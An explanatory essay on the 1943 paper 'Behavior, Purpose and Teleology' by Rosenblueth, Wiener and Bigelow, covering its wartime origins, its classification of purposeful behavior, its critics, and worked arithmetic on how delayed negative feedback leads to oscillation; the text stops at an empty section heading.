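# Purpose as negative feedback: the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, its critics and its descendants

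## Purpose in science before 1943, and the wartime work behind the paper

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, is a seven-page paper about whether science can speak of purpose. Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, Wiener a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Bigelow an engineer who worked with Wiener on aiming anti-aircraft guns. They proposed to keep the old philosophical word "teleology" only for behavior in which a thing, such as a cat, a human hand or a torpedo, keeps correcting what it does according to its remaining distance from a goal. Some writers date the beginning of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to this paper, though Wiener named the field a few years later. By 1943 philosophers and psychologists had been looking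 for an observable kind of purpose for decades, and engineers had been building machines that correct themselves for even longer.

### Final causes and the ban on purpose

Teleology explains why something happens or exists by the end it serves. Ernst von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the word to the philosopher Christian Wolff, who coined it in 1728, and the practice to Aristotle. Aristotle thought that we don't know a thing until we have grasped the "why" of it, and he distinguished four kinds of answer. For a bronze statue, they are the bronze (the material cause), the shape (the formal cause), the sculptor's work in casting it (the efficient cause) and the statue's purpose (the final cause). Only the efficient cause is much like what people now mean by "cause".

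Physics after Galileo and Newton did very well with efficient causes alone, and final causes fell into disrepute. The objection to them is that if a bird builds a nest because it will lay eggs there, and that "because" is causal, then an event next week is producing an event today. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, called the belief that future events help to bring themselves about "a species of superstition". Bertrand Russell saw no way to know in advance whether science should ask what purpose an event served or what earlier circumstances caused it, but he argued that experience had shown that only the second question led to scientific knowledge.

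Rosenblueth and colleagues made the same diagnosis. They wrote that teleology had lost its standing chiefly because people defined it to imply a cause that comes after its effect. They argued that when scientists rejected this backward cause, they also rejected the notion of purpose, which they still needed.

Ordinary purposes don't seem to require a future event to act on the present. Someone who fishes a tube of toothpaste out from behind the washbasin has a clear goal, but von Glasersfeld points out that past experience guides the hand. This explanation puts the purpose in the person's mind, as a present wish or expectation, and in the first half of the twentieth century a large part of psychology excluded mental states. Behaviorism, the school of John B. Watson and later B. F. Skinner, held that a science of behavior should instead study what an organism observably does in response to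 its surroundings. Von Glasersfeld, a critic of the school, says that behaviorists turned "intention" and "purpose" into dirty words because they thought the terms were related to the final cause.

He also describes a difficulty that the behaviorists' apparatus hid from them. A Skinner box counts a rat's lever presses but doesn't record how the rat got to the lever or which paw it used. A rat that has learned to run through a maze to food will swim to the food if the experimenter floods the maze, using quite different movements. So a list of the rat's "responses" is already a list of results that the rat achieves in various ways, and the data therefore include something like a goal.

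### Perry's thermostat

A few writers concluded that purpose might be visible in conduct itself. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Ralph Barton Perry set out to treat purpose as an objective phenomenon and came close to the 1943 paper's position.

Perry, a philosopher at Harvard, first argued that a process does not have a purpose just because it tends toward a striking final state. A moving body slows to rest, cooling water turns to ice, and the energy of the universe spreads out as useless heat. We notice the last phase because it looks different or matters to us, but the law that governs the process gives it no special role. The body no more slows down for the sake of resting than for the sake of any speed it passes through on the way. To say that something happens for the sake of an outcome, Perry argued, one has to show that the prospect of that particular outcome accounts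 for its happening.

Perry then turned to a process he called compensatory adjustment. An independent change in the surroundings disturbs an organism and releases energy that the organism holds in reserve. The organism's response cancels the disturbance and returns the organism to its first state. Examples are coughing and the faster breathing that follows when the muscles give off too much carbon dioxide. Perry separated a tendency *to* equilibrium from a tendency to *maintain* it. A clock that runs down has only the first, while a clock that rewound itself whenever its spring went slack would have the second. A candle flame does not maintain equilibrium either, because it recovers its shape after a gust only when the gust stops, and does nothing to oppose it.

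Perry accepted the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine as genuine cases. He considered it accidental that people had designed them, since such a mechanism might just as well have arisen in nature. His account also covered anticipation. A migrating bird that sets off at the first autumn chill is responding to a winter that has not yet arrived, and its whole flight offsets the whole change of season.

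Perry declined to call any of this purpose. He allowed that it would not be nonsense to call the thermostat's setting good and an open window bad, but he preferred to keep such words for plastic adjustment, which the system can modify. A thermostat's response follows from the disturbance and a fixed rule. The steady temperature results from that rule but is not the reason the furnace lights. Perry thought real purpose required behavior that occurs *because* it produces its result, and that one had to look beyond automatic mechanisms to find it. In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classed much the same machines as purposeful.

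The psychologist Edward Tolman, who had studied under Perry, took the search into the laboratory. In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), he counted an animal's behavior as purposive if the animal persisted until it reached a particular object and, over repeated trials, learned shorter or easier ways to get there. An experimenter can record both the persistence and the learning without asking what the animal has in mind, and Tolman still called himself a behaviorist.

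### Open loops, closed loops and servomechanisms

Engineers had terms for the mechanism in Perry's examples. A machine runs in an open loop when its results have no effect on how it runs. The usual example is a clock, which runs at the rate set by its works and does not correct itself if it is slow. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, compares such a machine to a rowing crew whose coxswain has been replaced by a phonograph that shouts orders and turns the rudder on a fixed schedule.

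In a closed loop, the machine measures its own result and acts on the measurement. The steam-engine governor has two balls on a spinning shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and, through a linkage, reduce the flow of steam. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and let in more. This is negative feedback, where "negative" means that the correction opposes the change. In positive feedback, the returning signal has the same sign as the original and adds to it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

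A thermostat shows why this mattered for the old dispute about final causes. It compares the room's temperature with its setting, the reference value, and the difference switches the furnace on. All three exist when the furnace lights, so the later warmth of the room does not have to cause the furnace to light. Whether a setting counts as a goal is a separate question, and Perry, for one, doubted that it does.

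Unlike a thermostat, which usually holds one fixed value, a servomechanism follows a changing one, typically using a weak signal to control a strong motor. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, gives the example of a ship's steering engine. The positions of the wheel and of the tiller, the lever that turns the rudder, jointly set the steam valves. While the two positions differ, steam drives the tiller toward the position set by the wheel, and the valves shut when it gets there. If friction holds the tiller back, the push grows, so the engine works more or less regardless of the load. But the feedback also creates a new way to fail. Under certain delays, a correction that is too abrupt makes the rudder overshoot, the next correction makes it overshoot further in the other direction, and the mechanism goes into a wild oscillation that engineers call hunting.

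Before the war, no single theory covered all this. Mindell follows four separate groups between 1916 and 1940: the Navy's gunnery contractors, the Sperry Company, the designers of feedback amplifiers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the electrical engineers at MIT who modeled power systems. Each had its own idea of what a "system" was. After 1940, a wartime committee on fire control (the aiming of guns by machinery) brought them together and gave contracts to many researchers, including Wiener.

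### The predictor

Wiener and Rosenblueth already knew each other through a monthly dinner that Rosenblueth ran at Harvard Medical School and Wiener regularly attended. At each dinner, someone read a paper on scientific method and the others criticized it. Both men believed the best opportunities lay in the neglected areas between established sciences. They had not yet chosen a subject, and Wiener says the war determined their choice.

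On 20 September 1940, with Britain under air attack, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, hoping for "some corner of activity" in which he could be useful. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) opens with the letter. Wiener eventually worked with Bigelow on the anti-aircraft predictor. Aircraft had become so fast that a gunner had to aim at the place where the plane would be when the shell arrived, which could be as much as twenty seconds later, according to an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003).

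The easy way to predict a plane's position is to extend its course in a straight line. This works until the first shell bursts and the pilot starts to weave. A pilot who could weave completely unpredictably would be very hard to hit, but Wiener could try to predict the weaving because the pilot's choices are limited. Too sharp a turn makes him black out and may break up the plane. His controls change the plane's acceleration, which takes time to affect its velocity and then its position. A frightened pilot also tends to do what he was trained to do.

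Prediction was a calculation from the recent track. The first designs could follow a smooth curve as closely as anyone liked, but the more closely they did so, the more easily small irregularities in the track made them oscillate. Wiener and Bigelow dealt with this problem statistically, using the way tracks of a given kind usually vary to work out which predictor would minimize the mean squared error. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes Wiener in a darkened MIT classroom in 1942, where a manually controlled spot of light chased one that moved automatically, to simulate a pilot's evasions.

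The predictor never became a useful weapon. Galison told Najafi that it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and that data from one pilot were of little use for predicting another. Officials who saw it still found those few seconds uncanny. Wiener gives a more favorable account, writing that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify a special apparatus, but that the mathematics was sound and the government used it to smooth data.

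The project contributed to the theory of purpose because its designers needed to know how people behaved, both the man in the plane and, usually, another at the gun. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that feedback was an extremely important factor in voluntary movement. In their view, someone picking up a pencil wills the result rather than the contraction of each muscle, and his movement reduces, stage by stage, the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up. If that was right, the nervous system ought to be able to fail as a steering engine does. So they asked Rosenblueth whether there was a disease in which a patient, trying to do something like picking up a pencil, overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. He answered at once that there was. Physicians called it purpose tremor, and it often went with injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

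The story is attractive because the engineers asked their question before they knew the answer. But it depends on Wiener's own account in a 1948 book, where he claims only to have confirmed a hypothesis about "at least some voluntary activity". Rosenblueth presented the ideas in New York in 1942, at a Josiah Macy Foundation meeting on inhibition in the nervous system. Wiener's dates are not always reliable (he puts a gathering of the group at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44, which Najafi and Galison place in 1945), but the 1942 date fits with the paper's publication in January 1943.

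### How much the war had to do with it

Galison traces the paper's ideas to the way Wiener modelled an enemy pilot. The gunner could not see the pilot or talk to him and had only the track of the plane. So Wiener treated pilot and plane together as a black box, a device known only by what it does, and it made no difference whether a rocking motion came from the pilot, a flaw in the plane or a gust of wind. He then treated the gunner on his own side in the same way, although he could have asked the gunner what he was thinking. It was then easy to extend this treatment to people in general, and to see intention as nothing more than self-correcting motion. Galison thinks this origin shaped the ideas deeply. Asked whether they could have arisen without it, he says that as a historian he would never rule that out, and adds that the war left thousands of engineers who had worked with feedback and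 knew exactly what Wiener was talking about.

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, agrees that the paper grew out of the predictor, but he emphasizes that feedback devices were old and that the new step was to generalize them as far as possible. He connects the erasing of the line between machines, animals and humans with Rosenblueth's thinking rather than with the predictor. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account from inside the movement, also starts from physiology. It goes from homeostasis, the name Rosenblueth's senior colleague Walter Cannon gave to the body's way of keeping its internal conditions steady, to the collaboration with Wiener.

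Perry's 1917 essay is evidence against any strong version of the wartime reading. In it he described a furnace and an organism in the same terms, from the outside, with no enemy pilot to model. The war seems to have supplied something narrower, namely Bigelow, a budget and a problem in which a human being had to appear as a term in the calculation. The problem mattered because the engineers' knowledge of how feedback goes wrong led them to Rosenblueth, and Perry had no such knowledge. The published paper contains no aircraft. Its examples are a target-seeking torpedo, a frog striking at a fly, a cat after a mouse and a patient trying to drink a glass of water. Secrecy may explain part of this, because the government at first kept the report on the predictor secret.

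## What the 1943 paper claims

Rosenblueth and colleagues open the paper by stating two aims. The first is to define the "behavioristic" study of natural events and classify behavior, and the second is to stress that purpose is an important concept. The classification matters most, because they define purpose and teleology by their places in it.

### Studying a thing from outside

Behavioristic study considers an object more or less apart from its surroundings and examines its output and how that output relates to its input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that changes the object in any way. Behavior is any change of the object with respect to its surroundings, so a rolling stone, a rusting nail and a talking person all behave. (Even a perfectly still object behaves if the things around it move, as Taylor (1950) pointed out in *Comments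 on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*.) Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admit that the word covers too much to be useful until adjectives narrow it, and their classification is meant to supply those adjectives.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow contrast behavioristic study with functional study, which examines an object's structure and organization and treats its relations with its surroundings as incidental. "Functional" here refers to how a thing works inside, not what it is for. A watchmaker who opens the case is doing functional study, while someone who checks the hands against the sun is doing behavioristic study.

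Behaviorist psychologists already studied animals from the outside. Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*, a close reading of the paper, locates the novelty in applying the same approach to machines. This is possible because things built quite differently can behave alike. Two years after the 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that one can get "the same output for the same input with different physical structures", a line quoted by Nahas (2025) in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on teleology in biology. Someone who records only the room's temperature and the state of the furnace can't tell a thermostat with a bending metal strip from one with an electronic sensor. Nahas treats the two methods as perspectives that each show something the other hides.

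### The classification

At each step the scheme divides one class in two and carries on with only one of the halves.

| Class | Divides into | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | active or passive | whether the object supplies the energy of its output |
| Active behavior | purposeful or purposeless (random) | whether one may interpret it as directed to a goal |
| Purposeful behavior | feedback (teleological) or non-feedback (non-teleological) | whether signals from the goal alter the activity while it is going on |
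| Teleological behavior | predictive or non-predictive | whether the object extrapolates the path of what it pursues |
| Predictive behavior | first order, second order and so on | how many paths the object has to foresee |

An active object may have taken in its energy earlier, as an animal does by eating, but the event that sets off its reaction does not power the reaction. Passive behavior is of two kinds. A thrown object gets all its energy from the throw, while a soaring bird controls energy that stays outside it, in the moving air. Only active behavior can be purposeful in this scheme, so when a hawk circles in a rising current to gain height, the question of its goal doesn't come up until it beats its wings. Gaian Systems describes the soaring as "active yet purposeless", but the paper gives it as an example of passive behavior. *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth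 and Wiener's 1950 reply to Taylor, later allowed that some passive behavior is purposeful. Nahas mentions a compass and a weighted roulette as its examples.

Active behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. For a torpedo, that would be contact with a ship, and for someone drinking, it would be having the glass at the lips. The paper does not define "correlation", as Taylor also noticed. This wording suits a chase better than a thermostat, whose work has no end. The paper does not mention thermostats. All other active behavior is purposeless, or random.

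Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reject the common claim that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed precisely for purposelessness. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but there is no final condition toward which its movement "strives". A gun can be used for a definite purpose, but it can also be fired at random, so reaching a goal is not part of the gun's own performance. They call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and say that engineers coined the word "servomechanism" for exactly this sort of machine. They therefore count a machine as purposeful only if purpose shows in its own performance, whatever the purpose of the person who makes or uses it.

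Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow next divide purposeful behavior by whether it involves feedback. They note that engineers also use the word for any return of output energy to the input, including positive feedback, but they set that sense aside. In their sense, an object's margin of error at a given time, measured against a fairly specific goal, controls its behavior, and signals from the goal restrict outputs that would otherwise overshoot. They reserve "teleological" for purposeful behavior of this kind.

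Purposeful behavior without feedback gets no signals from the goal once it has started. A snake strikes at a frog, or a frog at a fly, so fast that a nerve impulse would hardly have time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles and change the movement. Similarly, a machine that cannot detect light can be set to hit a luminous object. Continuous feedback works better, especially when the goal moves. With poor damping, however, it leads to hunting, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compare with purpose tremor.

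Some teleological behavior is also predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it foresees one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow and arrow is of higher order, presumably because the shooter must also predict how the weapon behaves, though Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow don't explain how to count orders. The count isn't obvious even for the cat, which must allow for its own speed to head off the mouse.

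Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argue that an object must distinguish differences in time and in at least one direction of space to predict, so its senses limit its predictions. They say a bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because smell tells it only about distance, through intensity. An object's internal organization also limits its predictions. They think it likely that the nervous system of a rat or a dog cannot manage predictions of the third or fourth order, and possible that this limit explains part of the gap between humans and other mammals. They cite no experiment for this suggestion, but they say one reason for adopting their scheme was that it could lead to increasingly complex tests of what organisms do.

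Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow acknowledge that their scheme is arbitrary. Each division picks out one interesting feature and leaves an "amorphous remainder". The criteria have little to do with one another, since one division depends on energy, another on an observer's interpretation, and a third on the timing of signals. One could equally divide behavior into linear and non-linear, or continuous and discontinuous. The three also chose these divisions because the scheme brings out purpose and teleology and applies to both machines and living things.

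In the paper, teleological behavior is a kind of purposeful behavior, so the two words are not synonyms. A striking snake is purposeful but not teleological, while a homing torpedo is both. Readers lost this distinction early. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, which came from within the cybernetics movement, conflates the two words when it reports the paper's conclusion.

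### What machines and organisms share

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow claim that the broad classes of behavior are the same in machines and living things, and that only narrow classes are exclusive to one or the other. For example, no machine in 1943 could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and no known organism rolled on wheels. They dismiss the idea that designers of machines merely copy nature, since locomotives would then have legs, and some machines do things that no animal does, such as sending radio waves.

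Functional study, by contrast, shows large differences between organisms and machines. Organisms consist mainly of colloids, including large and complicated protein molecules, while machines are mostly metal. A machine gets its flexibility from speed, and can use a million or more pulses a second where the fastest nerve fibers carry about a thousand. An organism gets it from many parts working side by side. A television receiver of the time built up its picture point by point, at some 20 million points a second, like a retina with a single cone, while a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods. An engineer who wanted a robot that acted roughly like an animal would therefore build it from metal parts and vacuum tubes. It could be faster and stronger than the animal, but its learning and memory would be rudimentary.

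Pickering writes that the paper erased the difference between machines, animals and humans. This is true of the broad classes of behavior, but in the same pages Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow list "deep differences" in structure. Their reason for studying machines and organisms by the same method is also cautious. They say that whether the methods should always be the same depends on whether one group has some unique quality that the other lacks, and that none has appeared "so far". They must mean a quality that shows in behavior, since they go straight on to list several differences in construction. An opponent who thinks organisms are distinguished by the way their parts build and maintain one another could accept all of this, because the behavioristic method excludes such facts from the start.

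### Teleology without a final cause

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow make several claims about causality and determinism, but say that a full discussion of both is beyond the scope of the essay.

The paper's simplest claim is that behavior can be both teleological and fully determined by earlier states. A homing torpedo, like a thermostat, responds only to present causes, since sound or light arriving from the ship turns its rudder. It steers by the same rule whether or not it reaches the ship. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats non-teleology, rather than determinism, as the opposite of teleology. A homing torpedo and a bullet are equally deterministic, at least "where determinism applies", a condition the paper leaves open.

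Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also claim that purposefulness, as they define it, is "quite independent of causality, initial or final", that is, of both earlier and future causes. They say teleology and causality share only a time axis. Causality is a one-way, "relatively irreversible functional relationship", whereas teleology "is concerned with behavior, not with ...".

This is hard to reconcile with the torpedo, whose steering is causal at every step. Nahas calls the claim "very odd" and considers three readings. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow might be contrasting a straight chain of causes with a feedback loop, but the claim covers all purposeful behavior, including the snake's strike, which involves no feedback loop. They might mean that talk of purpose only describes behavior and doesn't explain it, as some biologists later held. Nahas thinks they most likely assign "cause" to functional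 study and "purpose" to behavioristic study. On that reading, the worry that a future goal would have to cause present behavior confuses the two methods.

This last reading fits the closing sentence best, since that sentence uses "functional" in the technical sense from the first page. But if causes belong only to the functional perspective, calling behavior teleological classifies it without explaining why it happens. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also define teleological behavior as behavior that an error *controls*, and control is a causal word. The ordinary causes in the loop are enough for them to reject final causes without the stronger claim.

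### Interpretation and physiological fact

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. A few lines later, it describes the purpose of a voluntary act as "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". The definition appears to leave purpose to the observer, while the later statement places it in the body.

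Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow support the physiological claim with the argument about picking up a pencil, now applied to a glass of water. Someone who drinks selects the purpose, or "trips" it in their word, and the movements follow automatically. Physiologists had learned little about voluntary action by stimulating the parts of the brain that control movement, and the three suggest this is because an electrode sets off only the pathways leading out to the muscles and never a purpose. The guess is interesting, but the failure of those experiments gives their theory little support, because it would fit almost any theory on which willing to move involves more than the motor cortex.

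The two phrases are compatible if they describe different positions. A person who acts knows the purpose directly, while an observer sees only the movements and has to interpret them. Voluntary action would then be the standard case, and we would extend the word "purposeful" to a cat or a torpedo because they move in similar ways. This reading is supported by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's statement that the *basis* of the concept is the awareness of voluntary activity.

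On this reading, though, the concept of purpose rests on awareness and physiology, which a behavioristic study may not consult. Gaian Systems makes the related point that a voluntary act implies an agent with some control over what it does, which is closer to a fact about inner function than to behavior. Extending the concept to machines also drops what made purpose a fact in the human case, which was that the person selects it. Nobody supposes that a torpedo selects its purpose. Only a resemblance between movements remains, so for a torpedo, "may be interpreted" has no physiological fact to support it.

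### Feedback in all purposeful behavior, or in some

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divide purposeful behavior into a class with feedback and a class without. They then write that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back," but two sentences later they define the class without feedback.

The sentence in between explains that an object needs some signals from a goal "at some time" to attain it. The snake sees the frog and aims, then strikes without further signals from it. In a footnote, Nahas accordingly attributes the difference to timing. A signal from the goal only triggers the snake's strike, whereas in teleological behavior such signals adjust the action throughout. This is surely close to what Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow meant, and it leaves the classification intact.

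The paper stretches "negative feedback" past the sense it had just adopted. Seeing the frog before the strike gives the snake information about its target, but not about any error in what it has done, so this is a much weaker requirement. The strict sense could still apply if the snake used earlier misses to correct later strikes, but nothing in the paper suggests this.

The light-insensitive machine is a harder case than the snake because it never receives a signal from the luminous object. The person who aimed it did. If his observations count, the machine's purpose is partly his, like that of the gun, which the paper has just excluded for having no goal of its own. If they don't count, the sentence about all purposeful behavior is false. The stone thrown at a moving target is also a problem. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow class the throw as predictive feedback behavior, yet nothing the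 thrower sees after letting go can change it. Perhaps they were thinking of the moments before release, while the arm is still following the target. But a snake may also track a frog before striking, and they class the snake's strike as non-feedback behavior.

It is safest to read "purposeful" as describing where behavior is heading and "teleological" as describing how it is corrected on the way, and to treat the sentence about all purposeful behavior as a slip. Taken at face value, that sentence implies that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purpose in general as feedback, which they didn't.

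### Looking inside

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful, although their method leaves out what an object is like inside, so they ought not to need that word. Feedback seems to raise the same difficulty, since whether a signal controls a mechanism appears to depend on how the mechanism works inside.

Nahas denies any conflict over feedback, because the paper defines it through inputs and outputs that an observer can record. An experimenter can test for it without opening anything up, by launching a torpedo, moving the ship, and seeing whether the torpedo turns, or by jerking a fly aside as a frog strikes and seeing whether the tongue still goes to the old spot. "Intrinsic" then means only that the goal-seeking shows in the object's own performance, whoever is using it. A gun does not meet this condition, because it shoots equally well in any direction.

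Gaian Systems holds instead that feedback blurs the line between behavior and function again, and parts of the 1943 paper support this. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow base their claim that the snake gets no feedback on an estimate of how long nerve impulses take, which is a fact about the inside of the snake. They explain the limits of prediction partly by the "internal organization" of nervous systems, and they infer what the cerebellum does from a tremor that anyone can see. This is legitimate, since they never say that one should avoid functional study, but it means they couldn't sort their own examples by behavior alone.

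The outside test also proves less than the definition seems to require. By the paper's definition, teleological behavior is controlled by an error, the distance between the object's present state and the final one. Suppose a machine has two light cells and always turns toward the brighter side. It will chase a lamp and pass the test, though no part of it measures its distance from a final state. A consistent behaviorist can reply that the machine behaves as if the error controlled it and that nothing more is needed. But then "controlled by the error" is a summary of what the machine does under disturbance, and can't also be the inner reason it does it.

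Nahas traces an older sense of "intrinsic" to Aristotle and Kant. In that sense, a knife has an extrinsic purpose, given by its maker or user, while an organism's purposes come from its own activity. The torpedo is intrinsically purposeful by the 1943 standard, but its purpose would be extrinsic by the older one because people gave it both its mechanism and its target. The paper contains no argument that its standard should replace the older one.

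### A vague definition, kept

After the examples of the roulette wheel, the clock, the gun and the torpedo, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow say that their definition of purposeful behavior is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but that the concept is useful and science should keep it. This is a serious concession in a paper about method, because in the scientific vocabulary of the time a term had operational meaning if one could state the procedure for applying it.

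The concession is about the definition, though, and they want to keep the concept. "Purposeful" can be a rough heading for collecting cases, while "teleological", which they say "gains therefore in precision" from its narrower meaning, can serve where precision is needed. Wiener's later description of the paper fits this reading. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Wiener says that he and Rosenblueth foresaw that it could only be "a statement of program for a large body of experimental work", and a program can begin with a loose term and tighten it as the results come in.

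The loose definition is then the only basis for calling the snake's strike, or any other act without feedback, purposeful. The examples don't make that definition much more precise. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow exclude the clock because its movement doesn't "strive" toward a final condition, but "strive" already means to act with a purpose.

The narrow definition keeps some of the vagueness of the wide one. In its last and most careful form, the error that controls teleological behavior is the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so the definition again depends on interpretation. The error can't be measured until someone has decided which state counts as the purpose. The torpedo's builders have already decided this. But the goal of an amoeba creeping toward a light might be to touch the source, or to reach a certain brightness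 and stay there, and much of the time the same path would fit both. The paper gives no procedure for choosing between the two goals.

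## How negative feedback reaches or misses a goal

The 1943 paper describes feedback in words, but its central idea can be written in one line of arithmetic. The arithmetic also shows how a machine with a definite goal, a working sensor and a strong motor can drive itself further and further from it.

### Fresh and late corrections

Suppose a hand is 10 centimeters short of a glass. Call this distance the error, e, and let the hand move at each step by k times the error, where k is the strength of the correction. The error after the step is

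e(next) = e − k·e

which is 1 − k times what it was before. With k = 0.5 the error halves at every step, and with k = 1 the hand arrives in one move. Above 1 the hand overshoots and the error becomes negative, but this does no lasting harm as long as each error is smaller than the last, which is true for any k between 0 and 2. At exactly 2 the hand would swing forever between 10 centimeters short and 10 centimeters past. (A pendulum that loses a fixed share of its swing each time obeys a similar equation, though nothing in it measures an error.)

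Now suppose the correction uses the error measured one step earlier:

e(next) = e − k·e(previous)

The table shows both versions with k = 1.5. In the delayed version, the hand has been resting 10 centimeters short of the target, so the old measurement is correct at first.

| Step | Error, using fresh measurements | Error, using measurements one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 |
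| 2 | 2.5 | −20 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −12.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 17.5 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 36.25 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 7 | −0.08 | −44.4 |
| 8 | 0.04 | −59.4 |

Both hands first overshoot the glass by 5. The hand with a fresh measurement then comes back 7.5 and is 2.5 short. The delayed hand is still acting on the old error of 10, so it moves another 15 in the wrong direction and ends up 20 past the glass. Next it acts on the error of −5 and comes back only 7.5, which leaves it 12.5 past. Then it acts on the error of −20 and comes back 30, which leaves it 17.5 short. Its swings keep widening, to 20 past, 36 short and 59 past.

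The delay lowers the limit on k from 2 to 1. If the error is multiplied by the same number r at every step, r must satisfy r² = r − k in the delayed loop. When k is above ¼, the solutions are a pair of complex numbers, so the error swings back and forth. Both solutions have size √k, so the swings die out when k is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. At exactly 1 they repeat every six steps (10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10). Older measurements lower the limit further, to about 0.62 when they are two steps old.

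At step 1 the delayed hand is already past the glass, and the next correction pushes it further past. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this as badly damped feedback becoming positive instead of negative for certain frequencies of oscillation. A late measurement of the error is still roughly right if the error changes slowly, but it can have the wrong sign if the error swings quickly.

Warren McCulloch, the neurophysiologist who chaired the Macy conferences on feedback, gave the general rule in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*. The gain is the size of a disturbance after one trip around the loop divided by its size at the start. Feedback regulates only while it opposes the disturbance and the gain is below one. In the fresh loop, the swing that the corrections can reinforce changes sign at every step and returns at k/2 times its size. In the delayed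 loop, it is the six-step swing, which returns at k times its size. Setting each gain to one gives the limits of k = 2 and k = 1. McCulloch added that when the gain is above one, the oscillations grow until they destroy the system or reach a size at which the gain has dropped to one, where they continue.

The lag can arise even without a slow signal. Wiener takes an example from L. A. MacColl's textbook on servomechanisms, in which a gyrocompass steers a ship. Suppose the ship's deviation from its course sets the speed at which the rudder turns. The rudder's angle builds up from its speed, the ship's rate of turning from the rudder's angle, and the heading from the rate of turning. Because the correction passes through three accumulations before it shows in the heading, no value of k makes the ship hold its course. The usual cure is a second feedback loop around the rudder, so that the deviation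 sets the rudder's angle instead of its speed. Wiener thought the body needed similar help. A reaching arm has many joints, and he argued that the voluntary feedback from the task depends on other loops that maintain posture and muscle tone.

### Why prediction helps

One remedy for delay is to correct more weakly. With k = 0.5, the delayed hand goes from 10 to 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and so on, eventually settling. But a weak correction also responds slowly to disturbances, and a longer delay requires a weaker correction.

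Prediction allows the correction to stay strong. At step 1 the delayed sensor still reports an error of 10, but if the controller has recorded the 15 it sent out, it can subtract that from the 10 to get the present error, −5. It then sends −7.5, and the errors follow the first column of the table. Engineers call this kind of controller a Smith predictor. It relies on an accurate model of what its commands will do, so it goes wrong if the motor is stronger than expected, and it can't correct for a knock until the sensor reports it.

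*Cybernetics* describes a version of the idea under the name anticipatory feedback. If the part that does the work responds sluggishly, a device that anticipates can be placed ahead of it. Wiener's example was a duck hunter, who corrects the gap between the gun and the place where the duck is going to be. Wiener also wrote that the stability of such loops needed more study than it had received.

*Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model* (2025) simulates a fly that has to walk despite a delay between command and movement. The fly walks best when its controller predicts exactly as far ahead as the delay. When the researchers shortened the prediction, the fly stopped walking and the model produced mostly noise, though they did not include those runs in the paper. They propose that real flies also predict the positions of their joints. The simulation makes this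 plausible, but it only shows that their model needs prediction.

### Goals outside the system and settings inside it

The equation does not depend on where the error comes from. A homing torpedo's signal comes from the ship, which is also its goal, so if the ship moves, the final state moves with it. A thermostat gets only the room's temperature from outside. Its reference value is set on its own dial and stays the same however cold the room gets. The 1943 phrase "signals from the goal" therefore suits the torpedo well but not the thermostat, because a target temperature of 20 degrees is not an object in the room that can emit a signal.

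McCulloch sorted negative feedback into three kinds. Homeostatic feedback keeps a quantity inside the system constant, servo feedback moves a quantity toward a value that someone can change from outside the loop, and appetitive feedback runs through the world beyond the system. He admitted that these distinctions were "a bit arbitrary", and a thermostat can fit all three. Its feedback is homeostatic if the system is the whole house, but appetitive if the system is only the box on the wall, because the loop then runs through the air of the room. It is also servo feedback, because someone can change the target temperature with the dial. Similarly, an engineer could say that the torpedo has an inner reference value, since it keeps the ship's bearing at zero, but this description would not change its path through the water.

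### Tremor and the twitching cats

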